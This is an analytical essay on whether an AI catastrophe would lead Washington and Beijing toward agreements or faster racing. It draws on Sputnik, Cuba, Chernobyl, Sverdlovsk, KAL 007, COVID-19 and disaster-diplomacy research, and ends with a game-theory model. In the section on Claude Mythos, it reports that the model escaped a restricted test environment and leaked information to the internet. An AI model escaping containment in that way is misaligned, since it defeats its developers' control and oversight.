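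In 1958 the government created the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, to fund speculative military technology, and NASA to run the civilian space program. Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. The National Science Foundation's budget rose from $40 million to $134 million in a year. NASA spent about $145 million in 1959 and $5.9 billion in 1966, at the height of the effort to land people on the Moon.

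Missile plans grew too. In November 1957 the Gaither committee, a group of outside experts, advised Eisenhower to raise the planned number of intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600. He resisted much of its advice, partly because photographs from U-2 spy planes had shown no large Soviet missile force. His successor, John F. Kennedy, had campaigned on a supposed Soviet lead in missiles. In 1961 new satellite photographs revealed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles ready to fire, but by 1967 the United States had 1,054. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, later admitted that with better information the United States would not have built so many. The Soviet Union built more in response, and in 1972 an arms control agreement froze its force at about 1,600.

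Sputnik showed that Soviet rockets could cross an ocean, but not how many of them the Soviet Union had. Politicians and the air force guessed at the number, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted about it. Officials who watched a single AI system black out several countries would likewise know what it could do, but not whether a rival had one such system or fifty.

Many Americans compared the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its low-cost models in January 2025 to Sputnik. RUSI, a British defence think tank, judged that the alarm was real but that the release was not a turning point in the competition. People had also learned from the original Sputnik that the comparison helps secure funding, so anyone who wants money for an AI program has a reason to make it.

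### Nuclear explosions in space

A frightening display sometimes leads rivals to hold back. On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. In Hawaii, some 1,450 kilometres away, the electromagnetic pulse put out streetlights and set off burglar alarms. The explosion also left a belt of radiation around the Earth, which over the following months damaged or disabled several satellites, including Britain's first satellite and Telstar, an American communications satellite launched the day after the test.

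The Soviet Union was running similar tests, and on 22 October, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, it exploded a warhead over Kazakhstan. According to later Russian accounts, the pulse burned out a long telephone line and started a fire in a power station. Both countries had now damaged their own equipment. The Kennedy administration dropped a planned test at an even higher altitude, partly to protect satellites. In August 1963 the two governments and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in space since 1962.

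Nobody could confine the damage to an enemy, and both superpowers wanted to use satellites and send people into orbit. Both had carried out such tests, so neither was giving up something that only the other understood, as Stalin would have been in 1946. Each could detect a large explosion in space without inspectors on the other's territory. The ban also restricted them little, because both could go on testing underground and keep all their warheads. The United States even kept nuclear-armed anti-satellite missiles on a Pacific island until 1975.

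The damage to satellites was only one cause of the treaty, and probably not the main one. Public fear of radioactive fallout had been growing since the 1950s, and the Cuban crisis had frightened both leaders. For AI, the case suggests that two governments could give up a particular kind of experiment after it had hurt them both, such as releasing AI systems that copy themselves from one network to another. It gives much less reason to think they would give up the underlying technology. An experiment on a rival's private servers would also be harder to detect than an explosion in space.

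### The hostility a warning shot needs

People who want to slow or stop AI development often hope that a warning shot will persuade others to agree. For that to work, the public and officials must notice the event, be surprised by it, connect it with AI, and come away hostile to further development. If they come away impressed, or convinced that they need more AI for protection, the event speeds up development instead.

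A cyberattack could easily produce the wrong reaction. When Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign, it argued that companies should keep releasing such models because the abilities that hackers misuse also make Claude crucial for defence. This is reasonable, since defenders without good AI would be worse off against attackers who have it. But the same argument would apply after almost any attack, however bad. If a foreign state had carried out the attack, public anger would also fall mostly on that state.

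Battlefield displays of the technology are even less likely to help unite rival states. Ukraine uses armed ground robots against Russian forces, and its General Staff credits robotic systems with cutting its casualties by up to 30 percent. Footage of a machine hunting a soldier may horrify viewers, but many would still rather send a machine to fight than a relative. Generals in a country without such robots would want them sooner.

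The argument has limits. After enough attacks, people might stop believing that better AI defences will catch up. A loss of control also seems more likely than misuse to turn people against the technology, because no enemy would share the blame with the company that built the system. Even then, officials could fund a bigger program to make AI controllable, which might well produce more capable systems too.

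Public hostility to AI would also have to sway policymakers. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams cite polls showing that Americans overwhelmingly want federal regulation of AI, even if it hampers innovation somewhat. They think technology executives have had more influence on the White House than public opinion.

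### How Washington and Beijing read Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, and Anthropic said some of these skills had emerged from general improvements without specific training. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, the model had also escaped from a restricted test environment and leaked information to the internet. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave access for defensive work to a group of organisations that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, through Project Glasswing.

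Nobody had been hurt, so Mythos resembles Sputnik more than Hiroshima. Still, the announcement was evidence of danger, because a company had failed to contain its own model, as well as of power, because the model could break into almost anything. Officials in both capitals responded mainly to the model's hacking ability.

In Washington, Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, urgently called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them. The White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested that the government might license AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Technology companies and other officials objected. Trump was due to sign a milder order on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He said the United States was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026,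 *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order*).

He signed a revised order on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to CSIS. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify, and the Treasury runs a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. The order's stated aims include enhancing "global AI dominance", and it does not mention loss of control. CSIS points out that most leading developers already had agreements to let the Commerce Department test their models, and concludes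 that Mythos had changed the administration's approach very little.

Ten days later Washington showed more urgency about who could use the technology. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department had barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company had disabled both for everyone. DW reported that Washington lifted the order about three weeks later. Fable 5 returned worldwide with new safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained limited to selected American organisations. In just under three months, the American government had strengthened its defences and briefly treated a commercial product as a controlled weapon, but had not asked anyone to develop AI more slowly.

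Chinese commentators had seen at once that the restricted release put Chinese companies at a disadvantage. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, translated an analysis by China-based staff of the consulting firm IDC, who noted that Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies use much of the same software in which Mythos had found flaws. Glasswing's members could patch their systems early, while Chinese companies had to find the flaws themselves. The disadvantage is smaller than it sounds, since anyone can install a published fix for open-source software. Some reactions were hostile, but GeekPark, a Chinese technology outlet, published a defence of Anthropic's caution.

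By summer, Chinese authorities were also worried that Washington might use Mythos against China, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). They discussed limiting foreign access to China's own best models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), and one proposal would have made leaks or theft of AI technology a national security offence. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* described officials who saw Mythos as a possible offensive weapon and resented being refused it even for ordinary use. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Martin (2026) noted in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not claim anyone had used them against China.

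Some in Beijing also took the danger of AI itself more seriously. The day after Chen's article, China's internet regulator published a new version of its AI governance framework, which is guidance, not law, and lists loss of control as a core risk. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told the news agency AFP that incidents that served as "warning shots" had helped make AI a higher priority for the government (Gulf News, *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, 2026). He added that Beijing sees AI as something like electricity, which regulation can manage. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) argues that the leadership worries less about rogue AI than about AI that threatens its own rule. In May, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argued in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*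 that the new models were also a reason for the two governments to talk.

The clearest Chinese attempt to catch up came from the cybersecurity company 360. In June its founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented a tool for finding software flaws that he called "China's version of Mythos". AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quoted him as saying that such a weapon "cannot be held only by others". He feared what he called one-way transparency, in which Americans could use AI to examine Chinese systems while Chinese companies had nothing comparable. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* reported that he also compared Mythos to nuclear weapons. Stalin is supposed to have reasoned similarly in August 1945. But Zhou also had a commercial reason to alarm the Chinese government, because he sells it security products.

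Zhou admitted that Chinese models were still 20 to 30 percent behind in basic ability and said his company made up the difference with databases, automated tools and human expertise. 360 reported finding 3,432 flaws, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105. Jie Tang, the founder of Zhipu, expected a Chinese model in the same class as Mythos before the first quarter of 2027. Pukar Hamal, an American technology executive quoted in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), was more doubtful, citing China's lack of the best chips and of data.

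It is harder to show that Mythos caused any of this. Earlier in the year, 360 had announced AI tools for finding flaws, according to Insurance Journal (2026). China's five-year plan, which mentions AI 52 times, came out in March, when only a small circle knew of Mythos. As with the Soviet bomb, a program already existed when the rival's display made it seem urgent. Stalin then ordered a sudden expansion, but Beijing is not known to have made a similar decision after April.

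An earlier American demonstration may have helped inspire the Chinese program. In 2016 DARPA, the agency created after Sputnik, held a public contest in which computers found and repaired software flaws without human help. CSET's *Robot Hacking Games* credits that contest with spurring Chinese interest, and China held at least seven competitions of its own from 2017 onward. The American contest harmed nobody and tested defence as much as attack.

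## How hostile powers have behaved after disasters

Claude Mythos had hurt nobody when officials in Washington and Beijing reacted to it. Past disasters that struck while two states were rivals offer some evidence of what those officials would do after thousands of deaths. Most of the cases are earthquakes, floods and storms, which have been common enough for researchers to count. The great powers have also been through a handful of man-made disasters and one very near miss, which are closer to an AI catastrophe because somebody was to blame.

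### Natural disasters between rivals

The officials in RAND's exercises worried that other states would take advantage of the crisis. States seem to do this rarely after natural disasters. The political scientist Travis Nelson used the international EM-DAT database to study disasters that killed at least 10,000 people. According to the summary in *Starting a War in the Aftermath of Disaster* (2010), he found no case since 1950 in which a rival started a conflict with the stricken state. Stricken states sometimes started conflicts themselves, mostly when the disaster had set off or worsened a civil conflict and the government had managed the recovery very badly.

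This record is reassuring only up to a point. An earthquake usually leaves most of an army able to fight, and attacking a country that is still recovering its dead would disgust the attacker's own allies. A rival might be more tempted to attack after a blackout that also disabled radar and military communications. Only a few dozen disasters of this size have occurred since 1950, and few of them hit a great power.

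Other researchers found that disasters make rivals more quarrelsome. In *Disasters and the dynamics of interstate rivalry*, Lee, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) studied pairs of rival states from 1900 to 2010 and found that sudden disasters shortened the time before a pair's next militarised dispute, meaning a threat, display or use of force that usually stops well short of war. They attribute this to leaders who fail to prepare for a disaster or respond badly, fear losing office, and distract the public with a more aggressive foreign policy. The pattern was most common in countries with serious internal strife and in those with several rivals at once.

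The United States and China both have several rivals, though neither is close to the kind of internal strife that Lee and colleagues have in mind. If voters accused an American president of letting AI companies operate unchecked, the president would have the motive these researchers describe, and China would be an easy target.

Akcinaroglu, DiCicco and Radziszewski (2011) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Avalanches and Olive Branches*, which followed how relations changed after earthquakes in two long rivalries, between Greece and Turkey and between India and Pakistan. They argue that public sympathy for the victims changes audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for defying public expectations. These costs often stop leaders from backing down, but after an earthquake they can discourage hostility, because a leader who stays hostile looks heartless. Routine violence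 between communities weakened the effect, which helps explain why relations improved more between Greece and Turkey than between India and Pakistan.

Radziszewski and DiCicco (2020), in *Coronavirus, Communal Violence, and the Politics of Rivalry in India and Pakistan*, write that disasters reduce conflict only when leaders already want better relations but fear that their public will object. In the spring of 2020 neither Narendra Modi nor Imran Khan seemed to want better relations, and the two countries had their worst border fighting in two years while the pandemic spread. A long disaster also gives leaders time to look for scapegoats. False stories on Indian social media accused Muslims of spreading the virus deliberately.

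These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the researchers measured different things. Nelson looked for conflicts that followed enormous disasters, Lee and colleagues included far smaller confrontations, and Akcinaroglu and colleagues looked for warmer relations. Two governments could send each other rescue teams one month and exchange threats the next, which would support both of the later studies. The samples also differ. A study of two rivalries can show in detail how sympathy changed a policy, but not how often that happens. An average across 110 years of rivalries may hide a few real reconciliations among many quarrels.

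Full-scale war between states is rare after natural disasters, so *Natural Disasters and Political Violence* (Global Challenges Foundation, 2019) covered only violence within states. *Contention, Cooperation, and Context* (Canavan and Ide, 2024) reviewed research on political conflict more broadly, published from 2000 to 2022. In 55% of the studies disasters raised the risk of conflict, and in 23% they lowered it. Support for a link was strongest for low-intensity conflict. These percentages are shares of studies, so they don't mean that a disaster has a 55% chance of raising the risk of conflict.

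Tobias Ide found a more even split in wars already in progress. *Rise or Recede?* (Ide, 2023) followed 21 armed conflicts in Africa, Asia and the Middle East through major climate-related disasters. Six escalated, seven became less intense and eight did not change. The 2024 review *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk* offers a reason for the variation. Fighting tends to ease for a while when the disaster hurts the fighters, but rebels step up attacks when it weakens the state or benefits them. Most of this research concerns governments and rebels, but if it carries over to rival states at all, a blackout that hit both countries about equally would be less dangerous than one that crippled a single country.

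### Disaster diplomacy

Ilan Kelman has spent years studying whether disasters bring enemies together, a subject researchers call disaster diplomacy. His main conclusion, set out in E-International Relations' *Does Disaster Diplomacy Improve Inter-State Relations?*, is that disasters can speed up diplomacy already under way but do not start it. The effect lasts for weeks or months. After that, changes of leader, old grievances and the advantages of continuing the conflict matter more.

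The Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004 allows something close to a controlled comparison, because it devastated both Aceh in Indonesia and eastern Sri Lanka, which were centres of long separatist wars. In Aceh the government and the rebels had already started negotiating two days before the wave. They signed a peace agreement the following August, and the peace has lasted. In Sri Lanka the two sides quarrelled over aid and broke the deals they had made. Voters elected a hard-line president in November 2005, and the army won the war in 2009.

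Greece and Turkey are the most famous case. They nearly went to war in 1996 over two uninhabited islets. On 17 August 1999 an earthquake killed more than 17,000 people in Turkey, and three weeks later another killed 143 in Greece. Each country sent rescue teams to the other, and a leading Greek newspaper ran the headline "We all are Turks". *Greece-Turkey Disaster Diplomacy from Disaster Risk Reduction* reports that the two governments signed dozens of agreements over the next decade, after only 19 in all the years before, and that trade grew about sixfold between 1998 and 2008.

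The Greek and Turkish foreign ministers, George Papandreou and Ismail Cem, had been exchanging letters since May or June 1999, and before the earthquakes they had set up a working group on subjects such as tourism, the environment and organised crime. The earthquakes gave them public support, but the public's impatience for results nearly upset their careful pace. The agreements avoided the territorial disputes that had brought the countries close to war.

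In October 2020 another earthquake killed more than a hundred people on Turkey's Aegean coast. The Greek and Turkish leaders spoke by phone and tweeted their solidarity. Yildiz (2020), in *Disaster Diplomacy Will Not Reconcile Turkey and Greece*, predicted that nothing would come of it, because there was no improvement in relations to build on. In 1999 Turkey was moving towards European Union membership, and Greece wanted Turkish help in the Balkans. By 2020 the two countries were competing for gas. A couple of days after the call, Turkey extended the mission of a survey ship in disputed waters.

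When an earthquake killed about 25,000 people in Soviet Armenia in December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev accepted American rescuers and supplies, but relations were already improving, and he and Ronald Reagan had signed a major arms treaty the year before. Improving relations do not always lead a country to accept help. China refused all foreign help after the Tangshan earthquake of 1976, which killed at least 240,000 people, although its relations with the United States had been improving for several years.

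If Kelman is right, the effect of an AI catastrophe would depend heavily on when it happened. In late 2026 Washington and Beijing had a truce and a newly agreed channel for AI incidents, and a disaster could speed up that cooperation. A year of sanctions and accusations could end both the truce and the channel.

### Disasters with someone to blame

Greeks and Turks sympathized easily with each other after their earthquakes because neither side had caused them. A government that believed its rival's laboratory had caused the deaths would start out angry. Five cases since 1962 involved great powers and raised questions about who was responsible.

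| Event | Responsible | When this became clear | People harmed | Agreements | Competition afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Soviet Union, which secretly sent missiles to Cuba, though American missiles in Turkey were part of the reason | Within days | Very few | Hotline and partial test ban, 1963 | Soviet missile build-up |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, 1979 | Soviet military laboratory | 13 years later | Local residents | None directly | Secret Soviet weapons program continued |
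| Korean Air Lines 007, 1983 | Soviet air defences | Within a day, though the reason for the plane's course took ten years | 269 people from many countries | Airliner rules in 1984, air traffic link in 1985 | New missiles in Europe, arms talks broken off |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Soviet reactor designers and operators | Country known in two days, design faults over several years | Soviet citizens, and farmers across Europe | Two conventions within five months | Deep cuts, begun mainly for other reasons |
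| COVID-19, from 2019 | Disputed | Still disputed | People everywhere | Pandemic agreement in 2025, without the United States | Sharper rivalry |

### A near miss over Cuba

The Cuban missile crisis killed very few people, but it probably brought the superpowers closer to nuclear war than any other event. An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962, and on 22 October John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade. Six days later Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

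During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev fully controlled his own forces. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval, killing the pilot, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake. Communication was so slow that one of Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy in readable form, and Khrushchev had his final offer read on Moscow radio to save time.

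In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, and in August they signed the partial test ban. Both ideas were older than the Cuban missile crisis. The governments had been negotiating over tests since 1958, and American diplomats had proposed better emergency communications in the spring of 1962. The test talks had stalled because the United States wanted seven or eight inspections a year to check for secret underground tests and Khrushchev offered two or three. The treaty avoided this dispute by leaving out underground tests. So the crisis sped up existing diplomacy, as the earthquakes did for Greece and Turkey.

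The missile race did not slow. A Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, reportedly told the American negotiator John McCloy that the United States would never be able to treat his country that way again. In March 1963 the Soviet government approved a new intercontinental missile, the UR-100, and later deployed hundreds of them. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

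How much of the Soviet missile build-up came from the Cuban Missile Crisis is uncertain. The Soviet government had approved the R-36, another of its main missiles, six months before the crisis, and it was already so far behind the United States that it would have wanted more missiles anyway. But the humiliation made it harder for anyone in Moscow to argue for staying behind. Both countries exploded more nuclear weapons after signing the 1963 test ban than before it.

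### What secrecy did at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979 a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans making such weapons. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat.

Reports reached the West over the following months. In March 1980 the United States asked for an explanation, while the convention's members were meeting in Geneva to review it. Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan in December, and the superpowers were barely cooperating. The Soviet government repeated the story about meat. The convention gave no one the right to inspect the laboratory, and the only formal step left was a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

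The Soviet Union blamed tainted meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk and kept to that story for more than a decade. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States with medical evidence for it, and some American experts found the explanation plausible. In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin, who had been the local party chief during the outbreak, admitted that the military had been responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then worked out where each victim had been on 2 April 1979, the likely day of the leak, and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory.

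While the argument went on, the Soviet Union moved much of its anthrax production to Kazakhstan and expanded it. American officials had suspected the truth about the leak since 1980 and cited it to justify more biological defence research of their own. In 1986 the members of the convention agreed to report unusual outbreaks of disease to one another, but reporting was voluntary.

The 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk is the most discouraging precedent for an AI laboratory accident that does no obvious harm abroad. The Soviet leadership had no reason to admit that it was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, and it learned from the accident to hide its weapons work better.

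### Korean Air Lines 007

Early on 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner near the island of Sakhalin, killing all 269 people on board, 62 of them Americans. The plane had drifted hundreds of miles off course, probably because its crew had left the autopilot in the wrong mode, and had crossed Soviet territory. An American reconnaissance aircraft had been in the area earlier that night, and Soviet commanders seem to have believed they were tracking a spy plane.

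Within a day of the Soviet Union shooting down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in September 1983, the US secretary of state, George Shultz, announced what had happened, using intercepted Soviet radio traffic. Moscow first suggested that the airliner had flown away. After five days it admitted the shooting but insisted that the plane had been spying. Reagan called the attack a crime against humanity. By then some American intelligence analysts had concluded that it was probably a mistake, but this had little effect on what the president told the public.

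The American and Soviet governments both knew very quickly who had shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, but they drew opposite conclusions about why. Soviet divers recovered the flight recorders that autumn, and the government hid them because they did not support its claim that the plane was spying. Yeltsin handed them over in 1993, and international investigators could then explain the plane's course. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. American officials called it a tragic error, and Iranian officials called it murder.

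The Soviet shootdown of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in September 1983 worsened superpower relations for some months. Congress soon passed a defence bill that included money for the new MX missile. In November NATO began deploying new American missiles in Western Europe, as it had planned since 1979, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on such weapons.

Rival states did cooperate on aviation. In May 1984 the members of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that included the Soviet Union, voted unanimously to write into their founding treaty that states must not use weapons against airliners in flight. The following year the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union set up a direct link between their air traffic controllers in the North Pacific. The rivals could agree about airliners even though they could not agree about missiles, because neither side gained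 anything from shooting airliners down.

Reagan also saw the Soviet shootdown of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in September 1983 as a warning about nuclear war. He later wrote in his memoirs that if Soviet pilots could mistake an airliner for a military plane, an officer with his finger near a nuclear button might make a worse mistake. He refused to break off arms talks that September, and by January 1984 he was publicly calling for better relations. The Soviet leadership was slow to respond, and Gorbachev's arrival in March 1985 made a large difference.

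### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power station exploded on 26 April 1986. Soviet officials tried to conceal the accident, as they had at Sverdlovsk, but the wind carried radioactive material across Europe. Workers at the Forsmark power station in Sweden detected it on 28 April, and the Soviet government announced the accident that evening, after Swedish diplomats asked about it. The government still played down the danger, and the May Day parade went ahead in Kyiv, about 100 kilometres from the reactor.

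In late August 1986, Soviet scientists met experts in Vienna at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear energy, and gave them a detailed account of the Chernobyl disaster. Their candour impressed Western colleagues, although the Soviet scientists blamed the operators for much that later investigators blamed on the reactor's design. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the agency's members adopted two conventions. One obliges states to report a nuclear accident that could affect other countries, and the other sets out how states can ask for and give help.

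The conventions adopted after Chernobyl were narrow. They did not require any country to make its reactors safer, and the duty to notify other countries did not cover nuclear weapons accidents, though the nuclear powers said they would report those too. Still, the Soviet government, which had hidden the accident, accepted a duty to report future ones.

Chernobyl's effect on the arms race is harder to judge. In January 1986, three months before the explosion, Gorbachev had proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. The Soviet Union had also unilaterally halted its nuclear tests, and he extended the halt after Chernobyl. In September 1986 his government accepted compulsory inspections of military exercises on Soviet territory, which earlier leaders had refused. In October he met Reagan in Reykjavik, where they came close to agreeing on very large cuts to their nuclear arsenals but disagreed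 over missile defence. In December 1987 they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles, including those NATO had begun deploying in 1983.

Gorbachev later wrote that a single large Soviet missile could contain a hundred Chernobyls. The disaster seems to have strengthened his existing conviction about nuclear weapons, and it gave him an argument against officials who valued secrecy. The cost of the arms race and a weak economy would have pushed him towards a deal anyway. If Leonid Brezhnev, who presided over the cover-up of the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, had still been in charge, the same explosion might well have produced the two conventions on nuclear accidents without any cuts in weapons.

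### The COVID-19 origin dispute

COVID-19 killed millions of people worldwide, including in China and the United States, and could have become a common enemy for rival states. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, which let laboratories elsewhere start work on vaccines. The next day, Chinese authorities ordered the laboratory that had sequenced it to close for "rectification".

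By March 2020 the American and Chinese governments were arguing about where COVID-19 came from. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman suggested that American soldiers might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and Donald Trump began to call it "the Chinese virus". In 2021 a joint mission of the World Health Organization (WHO) and China reported that a laboratory accident was extremely unlikely, but the WHO's director said the question needed more study, and China rejected the terms he proposed for a second investigation. American intelligence agencies disagreed about the origin. In 2025 the White House said the virus had leaked from a laboratory, while the Chinese government argued in a paper that it might have appeared in the United States first.

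The dispute between the United States and China over COVID-19 is a close parallel to the case of an escaped AI system. Both governments had a domestic reason to blame someone abroad, and China, where the outbreak began, controlled most of the early evidence. Scientists still shared data, but the dispute ruined any chance of a joint response by the two governments. Relations were already poor, so the pandemic doesn't fully explain what followed, including the American restrictions on advanced chips from October 2022.

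### What agreement seems to need

A study of warning shots in The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, asks why some shocks produce international agreements and others don't. It starts from the work of the political scientist John Kingdon, who argued that policy changes when an undeniable problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. After comparing nuclear accidents, the ozone hole and pandemics, it lists five conditions that make an agreement more likely:

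- Existing institutions. An organisation that states trust already has the experts and the authority to call them together and draft a treaty.
- Clear attribution. The evidence of what caused the harm is unambiguous.
- Harm across borders. Several countries suffer directly.
- Political alignment. The main governments have reasons to cooperate that outweigh their rivalry.
- Ready solutions. Experts have already worked out a technical or legal response.

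Chernobyl met all five conditions to some degree. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, which could convene hostile governments when neither superpower could. The conditions were also in place for the treaty on the ozone layer. By then, the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes for the harmful gases, so it went from opposing regulation to supporting it. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released little radiation and hurt nobody abroad, so other governments learned from it but negotiated no treaty.

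After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up a body to inspect one another's plants and compare their records. Operators around the world copied the model after Chernobyl. An AI incident that leads only to domestic reforms might similarly provide a model for other countries to copy after a worse one.

The Option Space drew its conditions from these cases, so they can't test those conditions very well. Cuba, Sverdlovsk and the Korean airliner make a fairer test, because the paper mentions Cuba only in passing and does not discuss the other two.

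The Cuban Missile Crisis suggests that rival states can cooperate without first suffering harm across borders. Almost nobody died, but fear of what nearly happened was enough to move both leaders. The other conditions for cooperation were mostly met: each side knew what the other had done, a disarmament conference was already meeting in Geneva, and diplomats had proposals on file.

The 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk fits the list of conditions for cooperation, but it is weak evidence because nearly all of them were missing. The Soviet shootdown of a Korean airliner in 1983 met the conditions well enough, except that the superpowers were as hostile that autumn as they had been for twenty years. They still agreed on rules for airliners, though not on missiles. Political alignment may therefore be needed only on the subject of the agreement. The general state of relations matters most when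 the agreement would limit something that both sides want.

COVID-19 did overwhelming harm across borders, and the WHO already existed, but this wasn't enough to bring rival powers together. The Option Space contrasts the dispute over the virus with Chernobyl, where radiation could be traced to a Soviet reactor. The comparison suggests that attribution matters more than the amount of harm. The Korean airliner shot down in 1983 complicates this, because everyone knew who had fired and Washington and Moscow still fought over the motive. A clear cause helps most when the guilty party has stopped denying it, as Gorbachev's government had by late summer 1986.

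Political alignment is the weakest condition on the list because it nearly describes the result. If two governments sign an agreement, an observer will find afterwards that their interests were aligned. The Option Space acknowledges that its conditions overlap and calls them a rough map that can't predict outcomes. The other four are easier to check in advance, and the results for the blackout are mixed. Harm would cross borders, but the cause would probably be disputed. No AI organisation has the expertise and authority that the IAEA had in 1986. The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 is for exchanging information and has no staff of its own to investigate or draft treaties.

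### How far the cases carry over

There are too few great-power cases to calculate meaningful percentages. Writers also remember Chernobyl and the Cuban missile crisis because agreements followed them, so the famous cases probably make agreements look more common than they are. Accidents that governments successfully hid are missing from the record. For three decades, the Soviet Union kept quiet about a large nuclear waste explosion in the Urals in 1957. American intelligence learned of it within a few years but did not publicise it either.

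The cases also come from a period when the powers knew each other's weapons fairly well. From the 1960s, they could count missile silos by satellite. Gorbachev and Reagan could agree on cuts partly because each could see roughly what the other had. Washington and Beijing cannot count each other's AI models in the same way.

These disasters differ from an AI catastrophe mainly in that none came from the technology the powers were racing to master, except in part the nuclear ones. The Cuban crisis came from the weapons themselves, and it led to safer communication between the powers, but the number of missiles kept growing. Chernobyl's reactor design descended from reactors that made plutonium for Soviet bombs, but by 1986 nuclear power and warheads were separate enough for diplomats to write rules for power stations that did not cover weapons.

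After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union could promise to report reactor accidents without giving up any warheads. Civilian and military uses of AI are harder to separate, because the same model can serve a bank and an army. A promise to report dangerous behaviour in AI systems could therefore require a laboratory to describe its country's most advanced model.

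## Whether a catastrophe changes the incentive to race

The agreements that followed the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl left both superpowers free to go on competing. Washington and Beijing would give up more by limiting the most advanced AI, because each would lose its chance of getting ahead. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses, gives a way to work out whether either government would do better by slowing down after the blackout, though it leaves out a great deal.

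### The choice before and after the blackout

Suppose each government either joins a common limit on its most advanced AI or races, without knowing what the other will do. The scores below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

- If both join, each gains 20 and nobody risks a catastrophe.
- If only one races, it gains 100 and the other loses 100.
- If both race, neither gets ahead, so the prize and the loss cancel out.
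- A catastrophe costs each of them 1,000, whoever causes it.

Before the blackout, leaders in both capitals put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% if one state races and 5% if both do. A 2% chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 20, so a state that races alone expects 100 − 20 = 80. The state it leaves behind expects −100 − 20 = −120. If both race, each expects −50.

If Beijing joins, Washington gets 80 by racing and 20 by joining. If Beijing races, Washington loses 50 by racing and 120 by joining. Racing is better for Washington either way. Beijing faces the same choice, so both race and lose 50 each, although each would have gained 20 if both had joined. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the uncooperative move is best whatever the other player does, but both players would be better off if neither made it.

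The blackout changes how dangerous leaders think AI is, though it doesn't make AI any more dangerous. Suppose they now put the chance of a further, larger catastrophe at 10% if one state races and 18% if both do. If the rival joins, racing is now worth 100 − 100 = 0 and joining is worth 20, so a state that expects its rival to join should join too. But if the rival races, joining is worth −200 and racing is worth −180, so a state that expects its rival to race should still race.

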